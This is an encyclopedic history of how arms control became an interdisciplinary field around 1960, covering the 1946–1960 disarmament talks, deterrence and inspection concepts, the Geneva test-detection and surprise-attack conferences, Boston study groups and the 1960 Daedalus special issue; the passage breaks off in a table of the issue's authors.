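# The Founding of Arms Control as an Interdisciplinary Field around 1960

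## Arms control and disarmament before 1960

Arms control is any restraint or adjustment of military forces, agreed or tacit, meant to make war less likely or less destructive. Governments practised it long before anyone studied it. In 1817, for example, the United States and Britain agreed to keep no more than three naval vessels each on the Great Lakes. Arms control became a field of research between 1958 and 1961, when a small group of American physicists, economists, lawyers and political scientists, many of them in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed a vocabulary for it, wrote books about it and finally brought about a government agency devoted to it.

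The clearest marker of the change came in the autumn of 1960, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences devoted a whole issue of its journal *Daedalus* to the subject, titled *Arms Control* (1960). Its editor, the Harvard physicist Gerald Holton, wrote that nobody could have assembled such a set of papers a year earlier. He judged that the field had passed "beyond critical" late in 1959, using a nuclear engineer's phrase for a chain reaction that has begun to grow by itself. Later practitioners took much the same view. Looking back in the same journal, Carter wrote in *Emerging Themes in Nuclear Arms Control* that the ideas of 1960 now "seem obvious, like all deep ideas". The historian Benjamin Wilson is less admiring. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he described the founders as representatives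 of the national security state, including weapons contractors, rather than the independent thinkers of legend, though he does not deny that they built something new.

### The talks from 1946 to 1960

Before 1960 governments mostly talked about disarmament, the reduction or abolition of weapons by agreement. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own and manage the world's atomic industry. The United States would scrap its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. William Frye, who wrote the history of the talks for Daedalus, explained that Stalin saw the plan as a scheme to prolong the American monopoly, because Soviet scientists could never lawfully learn how to build a bomb, while the Americans would keep the knowledge and, for an unstated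 period, their bombs. Four days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban on atomic weapons with no means of enforcement. A year later the Soviet Union added periodic inspection of plants that would stay under national control.

The United States and the Soviet Union meant different things by "control". The Americans meant ownership and the power to punish, but in Russian, as in French, to control something is to verify it. The Americans also wanted to establish control before destroying bombs, and the Soviet government wanted the reverse. Delegates were still arguing over the order in 1960.

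In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, Nogee (1960) followed the talks from one forum to the next and found that the more fruitful groups tended to be smaller and centred on the great powers.

| Years | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1949 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | Impasse reported in May 1948; members gave up in July 1949 |
| 1947–1952 | UN Commission for Conventional Armaments | No agreement; Soviet walkout in January 1950 over China's seat |
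| from 1952 | UN Disarmament Commission | Two futile years, then handed the work to a subcommittee |
| 1954–1957 | Subcommittee of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, meeting in private | Five series of meetings, positions closer in 1955, no treaty |
| 1960 | Ten-nation committee, five Western and five Eastern states | Opened in Geneva in March; Soviet-bloc walkout on 27 June |

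According to Nogee, there were no serious negotiations between mid-1948 and the spring of 1954. During that gap, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen device in 1953, and both sides went on making bomb material. Jules Moch, the French negotiator, was almost alone in warning that they had already made too much of it. Inspectors can audit past production only to within some margin of error, and even a small percentage of a large stockpile could amount to many bombs. For example, if auditors could account for 95 per cent of the material for 1,000 weapons, 50 weapons could still be hidden. Frye concluded that no rational leader could now sign a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons and intend to keep it.

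On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government formally proposed stationing inspectors at fixed posts on the ground, where they could spot the large preparations that a surprise attack would need. Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's new assistant for disarmament, had similar ideas, and later that year the United States announced that it no longer favoured eliminating atomic weapons. At the 1955 summit Eisenhower offered to let each side inspect the other from the air, a proposal known as "open skies". Both governments had begun to move from abolishing the weapons towards making their use less likely, though neither had a settled name for the second aim. Little came of these proposals. An expert conference on surprise attack failed in 1958, though a parallel one on detecting nuclear tests was more successful.

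The talks on troop numbers show how poorly governments had prepared. In May 1952 the Western powers proposed a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and Britain and France repeated much the same figures in 1954. The Soviet Union had always insisted on cutting every army by a third, which would have preserved its own superiority, but in May 1955 it adopted the British and French figures. That summer Stassen placed a reservation on all American proposals to date. The Pentagon had by now pointed out that going below 2.5 million men would mean giving up overseas bases, so in March 1956 Stassen offered 2.5 million. The Soviet government eventually accepted that figure too, but the parties disagreed over what other measures should accompany it. Both sides then cut their forces to roughly that level without a treaty. According to Frye's account,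 the American government seems to have faced the consequences of the low ceilings only after the Soviet Union had accepted them.

Both ignorance and political posturing hindered disarmament talks, and better research would hardly have fixed the posturing. Frye wrote that the West habitually tied measures it did not want to more inspection than Moscow would ever accept, so that Moscow took the blame for refusing. In September 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev called for "general and complete disarmament" over four years. Western governments felt obliged to profess the same goal, though few people on either side privately believed in it. At Geneva in 1960 the Soviet delegate would discuss partial measures only if the West took the blame for abandoning total disarmament.

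### Deterrence, stability and inspection

If nuclear weapons were going to stay, the founders needed terms that the disarmament debate had not supplied for discussing how to live with them. The central term was deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by threatening a punishment that outweighs the gain. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and guest editor of the Daedalus issue, illustrated it with a skunk's defences and a policeman on his beat. The police example is close to the word's origin, which *Strange Stability* (Wilson, 2025) traces to nineteenth-century criminology. Wilson finds the word's first appearance in the nuclear debate in a September 1951 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, who had once run the criminal division of the Justice Department. By 1955 "deterrence" was the keyword of American security studies.

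For congressional hearings in 1959, analysts worked through a hypothetical attack on the United States with 263 bombs and estimated that it would kill 50 million people. A failure of nuclear deterrence could therefore be far worse than a policeman's failure to prevent a burglary. Whether deterrence could fail depended partly on where each side kept its weapons.

A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, especially one meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. Bombers parked on an open airfield invite such an attack because they can do terrible damage if they take off but can be destroyed on the ground. A second-strike force is a nuclear force that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate. The standard example in 1960 was the new Polaris missile submarine, which an attacker could not find. *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961), a report in the California Institute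 of Technology's magazine *Engineering and Science* on the institute's 1960 arms control lecture programme, gives an example of the mistake of deploying vulnerable weapons. In 1957 the United States had decided to base Thor missiles, which had a range of 1,500 miles and little protection, in Britain. Visiting British strategists objected that such exposed weapons were useful mainly for striking first, and that the Russians within their range would conclude that they were meant for that purpose.

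Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. If radar shows what looks like incoming missiles, a government whose forces sit on open airfields has only minutes to use them before they could be destroyed, while a government with submarines at sea can wait to find out whether the alarm is false. Economists and strategists later developed this intuition into a theory of surprise attack. It was immediately apparent, though counterintuitive, that a country might make war less likely by building more of certain weapons.

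Inspection is the gathering of evidence, by people, instruments or records, on whether an agreement is being kept. Verification is the judgment, based on that evidence and anything else a government knows, of whether a party is complying. Frye gave the example of a limit on the size of an army. Since soldiers can go home for the day of the count, one suggestion was to have international inspectors check perishable supplies, such as oranges and potatoes, in military warehouses. Counting the potatoes is inspection, and deciding whether the count implies an army over its limit is verification. Two governments with the same count could decide differently. Writers in 1960 often used "inspection" for both. Robert Bowie, a lawyer who had headed policy planning at the State Department and now directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, did so in Daedalus. He also loosened the standard for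 inspection, which could miss some violations as long as it made discovery likely enough that a government would not think cheating worth the risk. Inspection would then itself be a kind of deterrent.

### What separated arms control from disarmament

Brennan declined to define arms control precisely, but proposed thinking of it as "a cooperative or multilateral approach to armament policy". Armament policy covered the number of forces and their development, deployment and use, in peace, crisis and war. This description includes disarmament, a ban on nuclear tests (which removes no weapon from any arsenal), and even an increase in some type of weapon if it makes both sides safer. Brennan also counted tacit arms control, such as the undefended border between the United States and Canada and the non-use of gas in the Second World War, though he admitted that many colleagues kept the term for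 explicit agreements.

Bowie, one of those colleagues, defined arms control as any agreement among powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential. A textbook chapter by Larsen, written for the new millennium, still defines it in almost the same words. But Brennan's wider definition covers the troop cuts of the late 1950s, which both sides made without signing an agreement.

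Bernard Feld, a physicist at MIT, described a range of approaches running from armed deterrence, "which may require the building up of certain types of armaments", to universal disarmament under strict international controls. All of them consciously aimed to make armed conflict less likely. Feld distrusted any arrangement, however ingenious, in which one country's madman or miscalculation could set off worldwide destruction within hours. After deep cuts, he argued, a country that went to war would first have to rebuild its stocks, which would give others time to intervene. But he thought total disarmament without controls would tempt countries to cheat, and he wanted to begin near the deterrence end of the range and move towards controlled disarmament as fast as was feasible.

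The new term covered both those who wanted fewer weapons and those who wanted safer ones, so they could at least compare proposals, but it did not settle their old argument. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that arms controllers spent enormous energy dismissing disarmament as utopian, and that this suited the weapons laboratories and contractors they worked with. That criticism applies less to Feld and his MIT colleague Jerome Wiesner, who still named extensive or total disarmament as the direction to move in.

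### Two groups and an empty shelf

Two groups made the field. Feld and Wiesner belonged to the first, the physicists and engineers who had worked in the wartime laboratories, or the defence laboratories that followed, and now advised the government. Wiesner directed MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics and sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The chemist Paul Doty of Harvard served on that committee's arms limitation panel. Many of these men had helped to build the weapons they now wanted to restrain. Wiesner wrote that he and others had worked for fifteen years to give the country a strong defence and had watched the Soviet Union match each advance, until both nations had ever more destructive weapons and no defence against them.

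The second group were the strategists, civilian analysts who studied nuclear war in universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California with close ties to the Air Force. They included the economist Thomas Schelling, the political scientist Bernard Brodie and the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter. The scientists tended to start by asking what a weapon or an instrument could do, while the strategists started by asking what each of two opponents would expect of the other. The groups overlapped. Herman Kahn of RAND, for example, had trained as a physicist. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, in its profile *Benjamin Wilson*, also includes disarmament advocates and academic defence consultants among the founders.

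In his foreword to the Daedalus issue, Wiesner reported that discussion groups in the Boston area had been badly handicapped by the shortage of published work on arms control. He blamed "the lack of anything to publish" rather than secrecy, since hardly anyone had done the work. Military secrets reached the public all the time, through technical journals, newspaper columns and even the Congressional Record, but there was little on arms control even in the classified files. As a result, by his account, American delegations went to the conferences with very inadequate technical preparation and without a definite national position.

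The bibliography at the back of the same issue offers a partial check on Wiesner's claim. Christopher Wright listed 57 books, articles and periodicals besides government documents. Leaving aside the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that had covered the subject since 1945, only six of them had appeared before 1958. This count makes Wiesner's case look somewhat stronger than it was, because Wright left out nearly all the *Bulletin*'s earlier articles for practical reasons. Still, it is consistent with a subject that had long attracted commentary but very little sustained research. The economist Kenneth Boulding found "a startling absence of formal or academic studies" on what disarmament would do to the economy, a question that could be studied without a security clearance.

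Wiesner's colleagues gave him less support on secrecy. Brennan noted that the detailed facts about nuclear forces were mostly in literature that was classified or otherwise inaccessible. Feld thought that one study in particular would need highly classified information, on whether maintaining a hidden stockpile involves any activity that an inspector could detect. The difficulty of detecting hidden stockpiles was Moch's problem, and it had made abolition impossible to verify.

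## Expert conferences and Boston study groups, 1958 to early 1960

A ban on nuclear tests avoided the problem of hidden stockpiles, which inspectors might never find, because distant instruments can record the waves that an exploding bomb sends through the air, sea and ground. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, American and Soviet diplomats both suggested a test ban as a manageable first step, but they disagreed over whether scientists or diplomats should go first. Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Eisenhower refused political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system, so that a treaty could take effect soon after ratification. Khrushchev called this a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he gave way in May 1958.

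In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner recalled Eisenhower telling him after a White House briefing that the science advisers were working on the wrong problem. Eisenhower wanted a test ban, but neither the Defense Department nor the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, would help him get one. He soon relied mainly on the President's Science Advisory Committee, under James Killian of MIT, for technical preparation for Geneva.

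### The Conference of Experts

In June 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that the American scientists would treat test detection as a purely technical matter and need no political guidance. The government still balanced its delegation politically. Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral. In July and August they and their British, French and Canadian colleagues met experts from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania in Geneva for thirty sessions.

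The experts discussed detecting explosions by sound in air and water, seismic waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, so the number of stations the network would need depended on them. Seismologists hoped to tell such a test from an earthquake by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake, in which blocks of rock slip past each other, pushes at some stations and pulls at others. One clear pull rules out an explosion, but a station can detect it only if the signal stands out from the earth's constant background trembling.

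The experts recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* said at the end of August. They set the network's threshold at about 5 kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Even at that size, they expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like explosions, so inspectors would have to visit the sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* put this at two to eight suspicious events a month, each requiring a team to search 40 to 80 square miles.

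Still, both sides endorsed the conclusion that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, and diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, hoped that scientists from rival political systems would find a common language for any problem they could formulate scientifically. But the experts had seismic records from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test named Rainier, and had to extrapolate everything else from it.

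### New data and muffled explosions

That October the United States finished a test series called Hardtack II. Five of its underground explosions produced useful seismic data, which showed that the experts had been too optimistic. The Geneva network could offer 80 to 90 per cent confidence only for explosions of at least 20 kilotons, rather than 5, according to the *Summary of Print Volume III* from Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's published records. American negotiators presented the new analysis in Geneva in early January 1959, but Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider it.

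Officials in Washington drew different policy conclusions from the same data. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests. Dulles, who saw hardly any chance that the Soviets would agree to adequate controls, wanted to keep quiet about the findings and let Moscow take the blame when the talks failed. Eisenhower still wanted a comprehensive ban and thought scientists could design a workable system.

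Philip Farley of the State Department made a subtler argument, recorded in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. The experts had agreed that on-site inspectors must settle whatever the instruments could not, and Farley argued that this principle still held even though they had underestimated how often it would apply. His logic was right, but it did little to help negotiators, because a higher estimate meant more foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies.

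Killian meanwhile appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to repair the network without adding any manned posts. It met for two days in January 1959, and Foreign Relations of the United States' *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959) gives its proposals:

- **Surface waves.** Analysts could study the slow waves that travel along the earth's surface, which would identify as earthquakes at least a quarter of the natural events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.
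- **Unmanned stations.** Automatic stations 170 kilometres apart could fill the gaps between manned posts 1,000 kilometres apart. Each manned post would need about 35 of them, at $10,000 to $30,000 apiece for the apparatus alone.
- **Larger arrays.** Each post could have 100 seismometers instead of 10, so that random noise would partly cancel out. The panel expected the signal to improve relative to the noise by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. (If the noise at each instrument were fully independent, the factor would be the square root of ten, about 3.2.)
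- **Deep holes.** Engineers were trying out seismometers several thousand feet down, where they might pick up signals a tenth as strong. The results were incomplete.

The panel thought that with the unmanned stations, the network could identify many more earthquakes as small as a 1-kiloton explosion. But it based its estimates on Rainier and Hardtack II, and explicitly did not consider the possibility that a government might muffle its tests.

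Scientists at RAND had been working on that possibility since 1958, at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who strongly favoured continued testing. They calculated that a bomb exploding in a very large underground cavity would transmit much less of its energy to the rock. They called this technique decoupling. It could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a 1-kiloton one. If a country could dig such a cavity in secret, even the improved network might fail to detect its tests.

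In November and December 1959 a second group of experts met in Geneva. Barth, who read the verbatim records, found that they disagreed about nearly everything, including the seismograph. The Soviet scientists rejected the American data because the instrument did not meet the 1958 specification. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met it, Soviet ones included. The most consequential dispute was over how strong a signal an explosion of a given size produces. Seismologists express this strength as a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale. To estimate it, the Americans used all their readings. The Soviet delegation left out the smaller explosions, two Californian stations with low readings, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where it considered measurements unreliable.

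| | American experts | Soviet experts |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude *M* for a yield of *Y* kilotons | *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* | *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Mean magnitude of the 22-kiloton Blanca test | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Earthquakes a year above the 1-kiloton level | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller explosions, which a cheating government would choose. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 earthquakes a year above the 1-kiloton level. The monitors' task was now much harder than in 1958 by the American reading, but easier by the Soviet one.

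The political scientist Robert Gilpin, writing in 1962, blamed specious Soviet arguments for the failure. Barth is more cautious. The Soviet scientists were certainly trying to save the 1958 report, but Barth found nothing in the records to show that they disbelieved their own case, and the Americans had no instructions to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough for each side to interpret them differently, and every scientist took his own country's side. Decoupling is a partial exception to this even-handed account. The American physicist Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, defended the decoupling theory alongside Albert Latter of RAND, who opposed a ban. Because Bethe was arguing against his own political interest, the American position is harder to dismiss as politics.

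The scientists could narrow the range of plausible answers, but they could not decide how much risk of cheating a government should accept. Fisk had come to this view by 1961, when he chaired another panel on the test ban. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, he submitted the panel's technical findings and warned that the technical issues should not control the government's position.

### The conference on surprise attack

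The attempt to keep politics out went worse at the second conference. In July 1958, just as the first was starting, Dulles asked Killian's committee for a technical study of how to detect and discourage a surprise attack. In *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian*, he complained that none of the government's earlier studies had taken missiles into account. After two days of discussion, the committee replied that it could not do the job alone. Killian wrote in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that surprise attack was a problem "wholly different in kind" from detecting tests.

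The argument was that observers in the Soviet Union might add hours to the warning of a bomber attack, but aerial surveillance could give no more warning of a missile than its flight time, which was 30 minutes for a long-range missile and 15 for an intermediate-range one. To gain more, observers would have to watch for preparations, such as the fuelling of missiles. These would show that a country was readier for war, but not that it meant to start one. A breach of agreed limits on the number or placing of weapons would be a much clearer warning. A study of warning would therefore soon become a study of arms limits, which involved the military and the diplomats. Killian also told Eisenhower this in person, and Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records the president's agreement to a joint study with the Defense and State Departments.

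The Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky chaired the joint group, which included General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and Richard Bissell of the CIA. Even this group concluded that observation alone could not greatly reduce the threat of a massive surprise attack, and that limits on forces appeared necessary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and insisted that the American delegation discuss only inspection, because they considered limits on weapons to be disarmament, a different subject.

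The Chiefs never formally defended this position, but Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, pieced together their reasons from private conversations with officers. The United States relied on a few types of weapon, chiefly bombers and soon missiles, to deter a Soviet Union with larger and more varied forces, so a limit on just those types would hurt the American side more. The officers also feared that once the delegates had discussed a limit, public opinion and Soviet propaganda would push the government into accepting it, and Congress would then cut the military budget. When told that the talks were only technical, they answered that the Conference of Experts had been only technical too, and its success had pushed the United States into suspending tests with no inspection system in place. Given that summer's events, it was reasonable for them to doubt that talks would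 stay purely technical.

The Chiefs largely got their way, and the American delegation went to Geneva with instructions to keep to technical and military questions. The conference opened on 10 November 1958 with five delegations on each side. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy faced the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania. William Foster, a businessman and former deputy secretary of defense, led the Americans, with Kistiakowsky and Wiesner in the delegation. The Soviet government sent a diplomat, First Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov.

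The Western delegations proposed to study the techniques of observation and inspection and submitted papers on the value of an inspection system. In his opening statement, which the CIA (1958) transcribed from Soviet radio, Kuznetsov called the whole subject useless without steps towards disarmament. His delegation offered an inspection zone reaching 800 kilometres either side of the dividing line in Europe but would not discuss long-range missiles. The Americans considered the inspection measures for this zone obviously inadequate. The two sides never agreed on an agenda, and on 18 December they adjourned without setting a date to resume. That day, Kuznetsov accused the West of wanting control posts on Soviet soil to collect military information for an attack (N.Z. Press Association, *Conference at Geneva*).

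Kistiakowsky had also come home worried about inspection. The *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* records him telling the president in January 1959 that he had privately come to think inspection hazardous, even while his delegation was praising it in public. Inspectors would learn where American forces were, how ready they were and how well they were protected. If the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would attack with better information. He also saw no way to monitor missile submarines.

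Kistiakowsky said that by the end, both the scientists and the officers in the group thought inspection had to be combined with arms limits. If a country agreed to cut its bombers to a set number, inspectors would have ample time to check whether it had done so, and nobody's safety would depend on a split-second warning. Foster likewise told Dulles that resuming the talks on the same narrow basis would be useless, but he did not think they had been wasted. The Americans had learned how much military value the Soviet Union placed on secrecy, which protected its missile bases much as concrete would have. Even many of the Defense Department's officers on the delegation staff now wanted to explore an agreement.

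### The demand for sustained study

Wiesner blamed poor preparation for much of the trouble at both conferences. He wrote in Daedalus that the American delegations had lacked technical support, a national position, and even "guidance regarding rational objectives". Negotiators who did not understand the basic technical facts could not risk being objective, so they tended to assume the worst about every proposal. More technical work would not have been enough, because the government also had to settle political questions. Wiesner pointed out that the Soviet plan for general and complete disarmament might make both countries quite safe but leave neither with any control over events elsewhere, and the government had not decided whether that was acceptable.

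Wiesner and Kistiakowsky attended the same conference but disagreed about how well the Soviets had prepared. Wiesner wrote that the Soviet delegations often appeared even less prepared on technical matters than the Western ones. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that a high-powered Soviet group had been studying disarmament since the war, and that its members saw the weak points of each American proposal at once. Kistiakowsky may have had a reason to make the Soviet effort sound impressive, because Killian had just asked the president for a more sustained American study and the remark supported that request.

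After the two conferences, the science advisers set out what they wanted in a memorandum, which Killian passed on to the State Department in *Letter From Killian to Herter*. They listed questions that no single profession could answer. How much access should inspectors have, given that the United States would have to accept the same rules? Since complete inspection seemed to need tens of thousands of people, could inspectors instead check a random sample of sites, as factories did with their products? How could a warning system avoid false alarms that would raise tension? The advisers thought the country was harming itself by assembling a new study group before each conference. They wanted a permanent body with technical, military and political experts on its staff. It would be outside any single department, because a department's view would be "necessarily slanted". It would pay for research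 at places such as RAND, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard's Russian Research Center, and hold conferences that might last a whole academic summer.

Eisenhower had agreed in January that sustained study was necessary, but the departments kept arguing over its terms. When the State Department proposed broadening the American approach to surprise attack to include arms control, Twining replied in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* that the Joint Chiefs wanted different terms of reference. Wiesner said years later that the negotiations at home were always the toughest.

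### Discussion groups in Boston

While the government argued, discussion groups and seminars on arms limitation were already meeting in and around Boston, from about 1958 to 1960. Wilson (2014), in *Insiders and outsiders*, argues that arms control grew out of these circles, in which advocates of disarmament mixed with theorists of nuclear deterrence. Their mixing may seem surprising, since the theorists were working out how to live with the weapons that the advocates wanted to abolish.

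Wiesner's career helps to explain how a weapons engineer came to belong to the disarmament group. Before the war he had collected folklore for the Library of Congress. He then worked at Los Alamos, on the SAGE air defence system at Lincoln Laboratory, and on a committee that redirected the American missile programme. In 1957 he served on the Gaither panel, which Eisenhower had asked to study how to protect the population in a nuclear war, and he visited the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command in Omaha. The visitors concluded that the command would be lucky to get a dozen properly equipped bombers off the ground in the first few hours after an attack. By Wiesner's 1986 account, LeMay, then in charge of the bombers, cheerfully agreed and said he would have a week's warning and would strike first.

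Wiesner was shocked, because he had thought he was helping to build a force only for retaliation. He admitted that he would not swear to LeMay's exact words, which another member of the party remembered differently. He also came to distrust the intelligence estimates, because they so often credited the Soviet Union with whatever the United States could build or planned to build. In Daedalus he wrote more generally that each country was "running an arms race with itself".

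The theorists and the advocates continued to hold different views. CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (2014), the abstract of a talk Wilson gave at Stanford, describes a dispute in these early circles over the word "stability". Strategic analysts used it to mean a fixed balance of deterrence, while Wiesner, a control engineer by training, wanted to steer the arms race downwards through continual correction.

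Wilson uses this local history to correct the older view that arms control was simply a response to new weapons and Cold War politics. The records of the two conferences suggest that the older view deserves more credit. By early 1959 the shorter warning time created by missiles had led officials and officers outside the Boston seminars to conclude, too, that inspection must go with limits on arms. Wilson's account is more convincing on who took up the research and why disarmament advocates had a say in it, which the response to missiles does not explain, especially as the same few people kept turning up both in government work and in Boston. Wiesner went from the Geneva delegation to the Boston groups, and Doty and Kistiakowsky were both Harvard chemists who advised the White House.

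The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in the Boston area whose members came from the sciences, the humanities and public life, gave the groups an institutional base. The Academy set up a Committee on the Technical Problems of Arms Limitation. John Edsall, a Harvard biology professor, chaired it, and Feld, who was then working out the inspection methods he would describe in Daedalus, ran its operating committee. In March 1960 the committee surveyed the research that arms limitation still needed. Edsall and Feld also joined lawyers and political scientists on the board planning the Daedalus issue. The discussion groups, which had long complained of having nothing to read, agreed to help with it.

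## The Daedalus issue and the summer study of 1960

In 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran two projects on arms control, which later writers have often confused. Holton put together a special issue of Daedalus, which appeared in September, and the Academy's committee on arms limitation organised a summer study, in which experts worked together on one problem for several weeks. American defence researchers had often worked this way since 1945, and Killian's advisers had asked the government for something similar after the Geneva conferences.

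### Szilard's essay and Holton's decision

Holton decided on the special issue after reading a draft essay by Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American atomic bomb project. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at MIT, showed him the draft shortly before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it in February 1960 as "How to Live with the Bomb and Survive". In a letter of 25 May, Holton (1960) told Szilard that it was "actually your essay which triggered the chain of events". The essay had deeply impressed him, but a quarterly could not have printed it quickly enough, so he had decided to devote the whole of the next possible issue to arms control.

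Holton's letter may have been merely polite, since Szilard was famous and in hospital in New York at the time. Holton's preface to the issue does not mention Szilard and credits a general improvement in professional discussion late in 1959. But the letter is specific about who showed Holton what, and he gave the same account in September, though he was then turning down another of Szilard's manuscripts. The two explanations are compatible, since the essay could have persuaded Holton to act while the general improvement gave him enough capable authors to ask.

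Christopher Wright summarised the essay in his bibliography for Daedalus. Szilard imagined countries with long-range nuclear missiles punishing one another's threats and transgressions by destroying cities, according to a schedule of penalties announced in advance. A government considering a transgression would therefore know the punishment beforehand, and that punishment, however dreadful, would have a limit. Szilard called this situation "metastable", a word physicists use for a state that survives small disturbances but not large ones.

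He also argued that within such a system the United States and the Soviet Union might have a strong common interest in arms control. Both might want inspection of other countries' weapons and even of some of their own, and the assumption that whatever helps one side must hurt the other would become less and less relevant. This second argument is easier to accept than the first, which depends on a government that has just lost a city accepting that loss as the end of the matter. Holton seems to have responded mainly to the essay's urgency, since he did not discuss the scheme in his letter.

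Szilard had been thinking along these lines for at least two years. *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate* (Szilard, 1958), a rough draft for friends to criticise, described a stalemate that rested on each country's ability to destroy the other "to any desired degree". That July the American Academy of Arts and Sciences offered to sponsor a study in which he would arrange private conversations among American scientists, and between them and Russian scientists in Russia. The Academy promised not to restrict his imagination, but it expected him to consult an overseeing committee before any major new step and ruled out meetings meant to proclaim a consensus. Edsall and Wiesner were among the proposed overseers.

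Szilard was thus already part of the Academy's circle when Holton read his essay. This supports the view Wilson presented in his CISAC talk, that personal and local circumstances shaped early arms control thought. But Szilard did not appear in the issue. On 1 June he offered Holton an article he had just written for *Look* magazine, and in September he sent an abridged version of a forthcoming book. Holton replied on 28 September that the arms control issue had "just appeared" and that he had already allocated the coming issues, starting with one on the future metropolis.

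### How Holton and Brennan made the issue

Holton formed a guest board of ten, including himself, with Wiesner as chairman. Six members were at Harvard and three at MIT, and the tenth, William Fox, directed an institute of war and peace studies at Columbia University. The board had five scientists, engineers or mathematicians, two lawyers, two political scientists and one historian, but no economist. Brennan, as guest editor, drew up the table of contents in consultation with the others.

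The commissioning letters asked authors to cover the feasible routes to arms control and the obstacles, to explore the task's size and complexity, and to illustrate what was relevant to national policy. Holton wrote in Daedalus that nearly everyone he approached accepted, though he could give them little time. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid for the whole project. Holton thought that without its quick decision he might well have missed the chance to assemble such an issue.

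On 20 and 21 May 1960 most of the authors met about forty other specialists at the Academy's house for a closed conference. Everyone had received the drafts in advance. The guests included several kinds of expert missing among the authors. Duncan Luce, Howard Raiffa and Harold Kuhn worked on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Herbert Dinerstein studied the Soviet Union at RAND, and his colleagues Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen studied nuclear strategy. Harold Brown was deputy director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore. Two colonels and the sociologist David Riesman also came.

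The participants went on arguing by post, and several authors substantially reworked their drafts. The tentative contents that Holton enclosed with his May letter to Szilard differ in several places from what he printed:

- **Schelling** had been down to write on "Limited Arms Control Measures", but his article appeared as "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization". The new title describes what the measures are for, where the old one described only their size.
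- **Bowie** had started from the question of how hostile powers could reach agreement, and ended with "Basic Requirements for Arms Control".
- **Clarence Randall** was to have asked how the American economic system could help to stabilise a world without arms. His essay disappeared, which left Boulding's as the only one on the economy.
- **Erich Fromm**, a psychoanalyst, had a place among the "major issues and problems" for his essay on unilateral disarmament. In print it came near the end, under "related techniques and issues". This looks like a demotion, although Holton and Brennan moved two political scientists to the same section.

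Holton wanted a handbook. Szilard had complained on television about the lack of a source book, and Holton told him he hoped the handbook would make up for it. Wiesner, who had a wider public in mind, wrote in his foreword that Americans had turned away from arms control because they thought it was too complex and too secret for ordinary citizens. He argued that without broad public understanding, the country would be unable to find acceptable agreements or live with their limits. He also warned that no amount of study would solve the problem completely, and that governments would have to try out the results without "a blueprint to completion".

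### The authors and their disciplines

The issue had twenty articles by twenty authors, besides the preface, Wiesner's foreword and the bibliography. The notes on contributors in Daedalus give each author's post and earlier career, and the table groups the authors by training or profession.

| Training or profession | Authors and topics |
|---|---|
| Physics and engineering | Feld (inspection), Teller (feasibility and openness), Wiesner (comprehensive limits on arms), Kahn (hazards of the arms race) |
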